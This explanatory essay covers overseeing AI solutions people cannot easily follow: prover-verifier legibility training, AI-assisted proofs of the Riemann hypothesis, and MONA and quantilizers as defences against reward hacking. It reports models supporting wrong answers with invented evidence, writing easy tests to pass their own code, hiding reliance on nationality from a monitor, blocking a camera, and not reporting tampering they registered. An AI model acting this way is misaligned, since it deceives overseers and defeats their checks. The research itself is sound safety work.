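A model can have information that it doesn't report. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered 19 language models' answers while the models were writing them. Every model assigned lower probabilities to the words that followed the change, so the change had registered internally. Yet the models almost never reported tampering, and when one did mention something odd, it explained it as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. These models weren't specially trained to report tampering, and a probe might find information that their answers leave out.

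Anomaly detection can work even if the system doesn't recognise its solution as an exploit, as long as the system produces it in an unusual way. It might have flagged the programming model at step 40, because building an object that equals everything is very different from sorting a list. It would not help with the bridge designer whose simulator overstates the strength of steel, because the same error affects the simulator's calculations for both safe and unsafe bridges.

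## Turning a solution into one that people understand

An AI system can't report a flaw that it doesn't recognise, but an engineer who understood the bridge design might notice that the figure for the strength of steel was too high. Overseers could therefore try to turn an alien solution into one that experts can follow. But this may not always be possible, and experts who follow an argument can still be wrong about it.

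### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to four top grandmasters.

They represented each idea as a set of weights on the network's activations. In any position, AlphaZero's search prefers some continuations and rejects others. Let *z*⁺ be the list of activations for a preferred continuation and *z*⁻ the list for a rejected one. The researchers looked for a list of weights *v* such that

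*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

for every such pair in a set of positions, where the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. For example, if the preferred continuations have activations (3, 1) and (4, 5) and the rejected ones (1, 2) and (2, 5), the weights (1, 0) separate them, because the first number is always higher in the preferred continuation. The method favours solutions with small weights, so that each idea depends on few activations.

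To find the candidates that were useful for teaching, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each idea, then tested whether it chose the full program's moves more often in other positions of that kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared AlphaZero's games with human games and dropped ideas that the human games could explain equally well. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

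Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles based on the surviving ideas, studied further puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved a fresh set.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The average gain was about 22 percentage points, but with four players the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 46. If studying had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In the 2025 journal version, Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and the result a proof of concept.

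The study makes it plausible that people can learn some of a superhuman system's knowledge. It doesn't show how much they could learn, because the players saw only ideas that a weaker network had already learned. The discarded candidates may have included meaningless patterns as well as good ideas that are hard to teach.

The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero, since the correct answer to each puzzle was AlphaZero's move. That move is usually good in chess, but teaching people this way could pass on a system's mistakes. A student who learned to judge Go positions exactly as KataGo does would also overlook the danger to a ring of stones.

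### Training a system to write checkable solutions

Schut and colleagues tried to explain a system that had already been trained. Developers can also train a system to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with language models that solved school mathematics problems. They had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to follow.

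The method has three roles. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the helpful prover, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. A sneaky prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. After each round, the verifier trains on both provers' solutions, so it learns to reject the sneaky prover's latest ones, and the provers then train against the improved verifier.

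The verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. As training went on, people who had little time to check each solution also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the training had used only the small model's verdicts. But they judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so an overseer who doesn't know which kind of prover wrote a solution can't assume that it is safe because it is easy to read.

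The helpful prover was easier to read, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this kind of loss a legibility tax. The loss could be much larger for alien solutions, because the best solution to a school problem is usually one that a person could have written.

The method also needs problems with known answers, both to train the verifier to recognize correct solutions and to reward the sneaky prover for incorrect ones. Developers could train on such problems and hope that the clearer writing carries over to harder ones, but the experiment didn't test this on problems that people can't solve.

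One way to avoid the tax is to let one system solve the problem by any method, then have someone else rewrite the solution. Mathematicians did this a lot in 2026.

### A proof that experts improved

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long used to argue that other problems are hard. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

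The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps, and the first assumption was that no method could lower the exponent. The second assumption concerned finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* points in a network, which takes about *n*³ steps by standard methods. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest routes.

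The evidence that the new 3SUM method is faster has to come from the proof, because no practical test could have confirmed it. Ignoring constant factors, the method saves about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers. To halve the number of steps, the list would need 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Strengthening a proof is better evidence of understanding than agreeing with each line, because it requires knowing which steps limit the result. And because the theorem doesn't depend on how anyone found it, readers can check the rewritten proof like any other, even if it no longer resembles what the model did.

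### Explaining the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof was much harder to turn into something readable. Quanta Magazine quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who wrote that the proof basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge first indicated that it was 250,000 pages long, but Landymore reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000.

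On the day three new AI-assisted results were released, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked them by how "digested" they were. A human-readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids came first, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof, which existed only in Lean, came last.

People began working on explanations at once. By 22 November, Rubinstein (2026) had posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further hypotheses, but doesn't prove any of them outright. Three days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten Lean proof about 150 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein ran six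 kernels on it, and all six accepted it.

At the end of November, Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, presented a full account of nearly 700 pages that follows Sernau's arrangement but doesn't rely on the Lean code. Its introduction gives an idea of what a readable proof offers. The argument measures the volume spanned by a large family of functions in two ways. If we treat the family as filling its whole space, which it very nearly does, the two measurements combine into

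*A* − 3*L* − 2*I* ≤ *A* − *mR* + *L*.

Here *R* measures how far the primes stray from their expected distribution up to *x*, *A* is a common scale, *L* and *I* are error terms, and *m* is the length of a chain of transformations called theta lifts. The *A* cancels, leaving

*R* ≤ (4*L* + 2*I*) / *m*.

The chain has about √*x* links. After rescaling, the error terms contribute only a very small power of *x*, so the primes' deviation shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*x*, or *x*^(−0.5). A zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6 would require larger deviations, of about *x*^(−0.4), so no such zero exists. The same reasoning rules out every real part above 1/2, and a symmetry of the zeta function then rules out those below it.

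A reader can now see why the chain has to be so long. With only *x*^0.4 links and the same error terms, the bound would be about *x*^(−0.4), and the argument could exclude only zeros with real part above 0.6. A kernel's check does not give this kind of explanation. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with choosing the length.

Those few lines leave out almost all the work, which is proving the two measurements. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved. Liu tries to prove everything, and AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the drafting, reasoning and checking. Experts will need time to read the result, and Liu already thanks one reader for finding an error. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript, a mistake in the written account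 wouldn't undermine the theorem.

### What mathematicians lose without an explanation

Many mathematicians value famous problems mainly for the ideas that come from trying to solve them. Five days before OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) warned in a series of posts that such a solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Engineers can already simulate fluids well enough for practical purposes, so a bare answer would change little for them. Tao had hoped that AI tools would help solve the problem and prepare the next round of progress.

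Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who writes about mathematics as an outsider, calls the gap between certifying a theorem and understanding it an "understanding debt". He worries that people can't apply a method to the next problem unless they know why it worked. Within days of the certification, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration whose goals include a human-readable proof.

Despite this worry, the method has spread quickly. Liu reports that he and the AI company Axiom independently released proofs on 29 November, nine days after Alpöge's release, that use the same general strategy to extend the result to many other number systems. AI systems may therefore be able to reuse a method before most experts have absorbed it. That would produce more results, but it would leave people further behind and would not help an overseer whose problem has no formal statement.

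### Convincing but false

In the Riemann case, people are trying to understand a result that a kernel has already checked. Outside mathematics, an overseer may have to use the explanation as the check and accept a solution because experts now follow it, which is much riskier.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human approval to train language models to answer questions about long texts and to solve programming problems. People who had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer approved of more answers after the training, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead, but some had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, or to write faulty programs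 that passed the simple tests people tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone. The models' answers became more accurate, but people's approval of them rose only slightly or fell. On questions about texts, the explanations were often unconvincing, so people marked themselves as unsure. An overseer who accepts only well-explained solutions could therefore reject genuine ones and accept exploits with convincing explanations.

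Suppose again that a solution has a 60% chance of being an exploit. If experts find the explanations convincing for 90% of genuine solutions and 20% of exploits, a convincing explanation lowers that chance to 25%. But if training on approval makes 70% of exploits convincing, a convincing explanation lowers it only to 54%, though the experts may feel just as confident.

People can also convince themselves of a flawed argument without help from an AI system. Fukui recalls that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after publishing it, and concluded that readers seldom check a trusted author's difficult arguments in detail. Fukui's own example is a 60-page argument that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. He believed it until he tried to write it in Lean, which forced him to state a claim he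 had skipped. He had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but he needed to show that their values are never square numbers. The first claim does not imply the second, since *t*² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial, but its value at *t* = 0 is 1, which is a square number.

More time and better experts reduce such mistakes, but an explanation can also be sound and still fail to describe what the system did. This matters for a drug, though not for a proof that people can check for themselves. Suppose an AI system proposes a molecule with the explanation that it works by blocking a certain enzyme. Chemists may approve the molecule because they find this explanation reasonable, even though the system chose it because of a fault in its training data.

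The chemists can still learn something by using the explanation to choose experiments that test it. If the molecule works by blocking the enzyme, it should have no effect on cells that lack the enzyme, and other molecules that block the enzyme should have a similar effect. An exploit would probably fail at least one of these tests. When the experiments are impossible or too dangerous, the chemists have only their own judgment of the explanation to rely on, and a system trained to satisfy them may have learned what they find convincing.

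## Training systems to use only plans that overseers can follow

The methods described so far are meant to judge a solution after an AI system has found it. Developers could instead train the system so that it has no reason to look for plans its overseers can't follow. They would then have fewer exploits to catch, but they would also give up some genuine solutions.

Farquhar and colleagues developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) for this purpose. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through two or more steps that work only in combination. For example, an agent might block a camera and later do something the camera would have recorded. In *single-step reward hacking*, one bad action earns a high reward by itself.

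### Two training objectives

Suppose a system in situation *s* takes action *a*, which leads to a new situation *s*′. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the system to maximise

*r*(*s*, *a*) + E[*v*(*s*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward and *v*(*s*′) is the total reward the system can expect from the new situation onwards. MONA trains it to maximise

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*),

where *A* is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing how things turned out.

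Ordinary training credits an early action for every later reward it makes possible, including rewards from an exploit that nobody has noticed. MONA also credits an action for future benefits, but only for those the overseer expects.

Suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 0.1 for correct tests, whether thorough or easy, plus the share of those tests that the program passes. Its programs would pass 60% of thorough tests and all easy tests.

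| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Later reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| What ordinary training counts when the system writes the tests | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| What MONA counts when the system writes the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the system towards easy tests, while MONA gives it no reason to prefer them, even though the overseer hasn't noticed the problem. If the overseer thought thorough tests would be more useful and scored them higher, MONA would push the system towards those.

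Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about what a system could gain from controlling. Under ordinary training, it can gain from controlling every later situation and reward. Under MONA, it can gain only from controlling the immediate result of its action and the scores for that action, so it still has an incentive to make an action look more useful than it is.

A system trained this way can do better than its overseer. Suppose the overseer can forecast exactly how well an expert would do from any new situation. At each step, the system can choose the expert's action or one with a better forecast, so it does at least as well as the expert if training works perfectly. With ideal forecasts, it would do as well as any system could. In practice, the quality of the overseer's forecasts limits what the system can learn.

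### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks they designed to allow multi-step hacking. Both methods used the same rewards at each step, and the only difference was that ordinary training also counted later rewards towards earlier actions. Many developers already score a system's individual steps, but this doesn't remove the incentive for a multi-step hack if training still adds up the rewards over the whole task.

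In the first task, which was programming, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model, wrote ten tests for each problem and then a program. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests and programs that passed them without solving the full problem. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its programs did worse on held-out tests. The model trained with MONA also tried the hack during training but didn't learn to rely on it.

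In the second task, the model had to decide on loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave out the nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

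The model given ordinary training scored higher than should have been possible without knowing applicants' nationality, yet the monitor almost never flagged it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The same change did not affect the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality. An overseer who looked only at the decisions and the monitor's reports would have preferred the model that broke the rule.

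The third task used a small grid, where longer plans were easier to study. The agent was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box and lost 0.01 for every other move. An intended solution of 6 moves would earn 0.95, while a 20-move hack would earn 1.82.

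An agent gains from blocking the camera only if its training counts rewards far enough ahead to include the second box. Farquhar and colleagues varied this planning horizon. With accurate forecasts from the overseer and a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did the task as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to hack. When the forecasts contained random errors, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which it did well without hacking, but an overseer who can't recognise the hack would have trouble choosing that horizon.

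### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer might try to improve a forecast by letting the task run to the end and seeing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. After the model in training rewrote an application, a fixed copy of that model made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval score for the rewrite.

Multi-step hacking returned, because the model in training couldn't benefit from its own later decision but could benefit from the copy's. It learned to rewrite applications in ways that led the copy to use nationality, and the decisions changed when the researchers changed the nationality. The training was as short-sighted as before, so short-sightedness alone doesn't prevent multi-step hacking. The approval also has to depend on whether the action looks sensible to the overseer, regardless of its actual result.

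Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing the approval score, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the score | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | The overseer has to know how to finish it |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the AI carries on | The overseer may misjudge the action |
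| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | The AI can steer the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Has the AI finish the task in a simulator | The incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| Has the AI finish the task in the real world | This is ordinary training |

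They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues tested on shopping assistants is further down the list. It can expose a single misleading answer, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can also reward plans that nobody understands.

### The price

If Go experts had been the overseers scoring AlphaGo's moves, they would have predicted little benefit from Move 37, and training would have made AlphaGo less likely to play it. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA.

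That would have had no benefit in Go, where the reward was right. When the reward may be wrong, MONA discourages exploits as well as discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off between a system's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions are beneficial. The right balance depends on how much developers could gain from a surprising success and how much harm a hidden failure could do.

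Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA's drawbacks outweighed its benefits for the systems of early 2025. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking and fix any they found, because people could probably still catch it before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can leave the exploits that the monitor misses, which they compared to a weak antibiotic leaving the most resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, a system gains nothing by disguising an action unless the disguise itself looks useful to the overseer.

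MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could wait until the second step and write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. Advice that flatters a user is another single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are usually easier to detect, provided each step is small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and too small to do serious damage. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for very capable systems.

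Even for multi-step hacks, MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour. A series of actions that each look best to the overseer could lead to an exploit by accident. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system might also have its own goals, different from its reward, and take a step now that commits it to pursuing them later.

### A partial reproduction

MONA needs forecasts, and in the grid experiment the researchers calculated them from a policy that already did the task properly. An overseer facing a new problem has no such policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact forecasts with learned ones. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to a hack, and the reward was the difference between them.

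| Training | Agent hacked | Agent did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published figures without repeating the training. Only the last row is a new result. The agent with learned forecasts never hacked, but it rarely completed the task either, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Longer training might have made it competent or brought the hacking back. The classifiers also learned from examples of the hack, which an overseer wouldn't have for an exploit that nobody has recognised.

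### Objections and replies

When Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA on an online forum, one reader asked whether a system trained this way would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done in the real world. One of the researchers replied with the example of booking a restaurant table. The overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu page, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking page, so the agent would be slightly inefficient but still useful. He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which would prevent many simple mistakes.

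That answer works for tasks the overseer knows how to do. For more capable systems, another of the researchers suggested having AI debaters argue about which step is better, with a person in the loop. The person would mark down any leap they couldn't follow, even a correct one, and prefer a longer series of steps that each made sense. He conceded that a clever enough system might eventually confuse the person completely, but thought it clearly easier to fool someone about the result of a weeks-long task than about a single step. The experiments on misplaced trust in AI advice suggest that fooling someone about a single step might still be fairly easy if it requires knowledge they lack.

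The same reader asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked. The reply was that MONA usually lowers the measured reward, and that there wasn't yet much serious reward hacking to prevent. The second reason has since weakened, given how much cheating METR found in early 2026. But MONA would address only cheating that takes several steps.

Another proposal was to let a weaker, trusted model make the decisions and train a stronger model to give advice that the weaker one rates highly. One of the researchers objected that if developers also train the weaker model to succeed at the task, it will learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggests and will stop limiting what that model can do. The researcher added that if developers train the stronger model only to persuade the weaker one, they probably lose much of what makes reinforcement learning useful.

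The largest gap in the evidence is how well MONA performs on ordinary tasks. A reader asked for tests on problems not chosen for being easy to hack, to see whether MONA could compete with standard training. The researchers said they would like to see this too, but that they had struggled to get any multi-step training to work on language models in more realistic settings and that most of the team had moved on to other work.

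### Quantilizers

An older proposal limits how hard a system searches instead of how far ahead it looks. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as those an expert might take. It ranks these by their score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1, it imitates the expert, and as *q* approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that an expert might ever take.

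The experts would take actions in the top fraction *q* with total probability *q*, so choosing only among these actions multiplies the probability of each by 1/*q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely, so expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if the system imitated the experts.

Suppose experts are equally likely to propose any of 10,000 plans. The highest-scoring plan is an exploit that would cause $1 million of damage, the second-highest is a brilliant discovery, and the rest are harmless and ordinary.

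| How the system chooses | Chance of the exploit | Expected damage | Chance of the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all the plans | 0.01% | $100 | 0.01% |
| At random from the top 10% | 0.1% | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 1% | 1% | $10,000 | 1% |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 10% | $100,000 | 10% |
| The highest score | 100% | $1 million | 0% |

Choosing from the top 1% makes the exploit 100 times less likely than choosing the highest-scoring plan does. But the system then has only a 1% chance of finding the discovery, because the limit applies to every rare plan, good or bad. If no expert would propose the discovery, it isn't among the 10,000 plans and the system can't find it. A quantilizer therefore gives up most alien solutions because experts would be unlikely to propose them, whereas MONA gives them up because the overseer can't foresee their value.

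The overseer also has to choose *q* and the trusted distribution without knowing where the exploits are. *Embedded Agency (2019)* warns that stricter selection will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the example, the overseer would see the average score rise when selection moved from the top 1% to the top 0.1%, but would not see the tenfold increase in expected damage.

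The guarantee is useful only if the experts' own actions do little harm on average. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines a further condition, that the score may overrate a plan but there must be a limit to how far it underrates one. Otherwise, hidden benefits in some of the experts' plans could offset hidden harm in others. A quantilizer might then select the harmful plans and leave out the beneficial ones, and there would be no guaranteed limit on the loss.

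Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward. A system trained to maximise this score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations outperformed the maximising systems in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1% of the demonstrations. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though the guarantee applied to one of them. The theory assumes that the system samples exactly from the top fraction, but these systems learned an approximation from a limited number of examples.

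The limit also weakens when a system makes many decisions in a row. If it chooses separately from the top 10% at each of six steps, a sequence of actions can become a million times more likely than it was among the experts. To keep the original limit, the system has to choose among complete plans. Quantilizing step by step therefore gives little protection against the multi-step exploits that MONA is designed to prevent. Unlike MONA, though, it does limit how often a system takes a rare harmful action in a single step.
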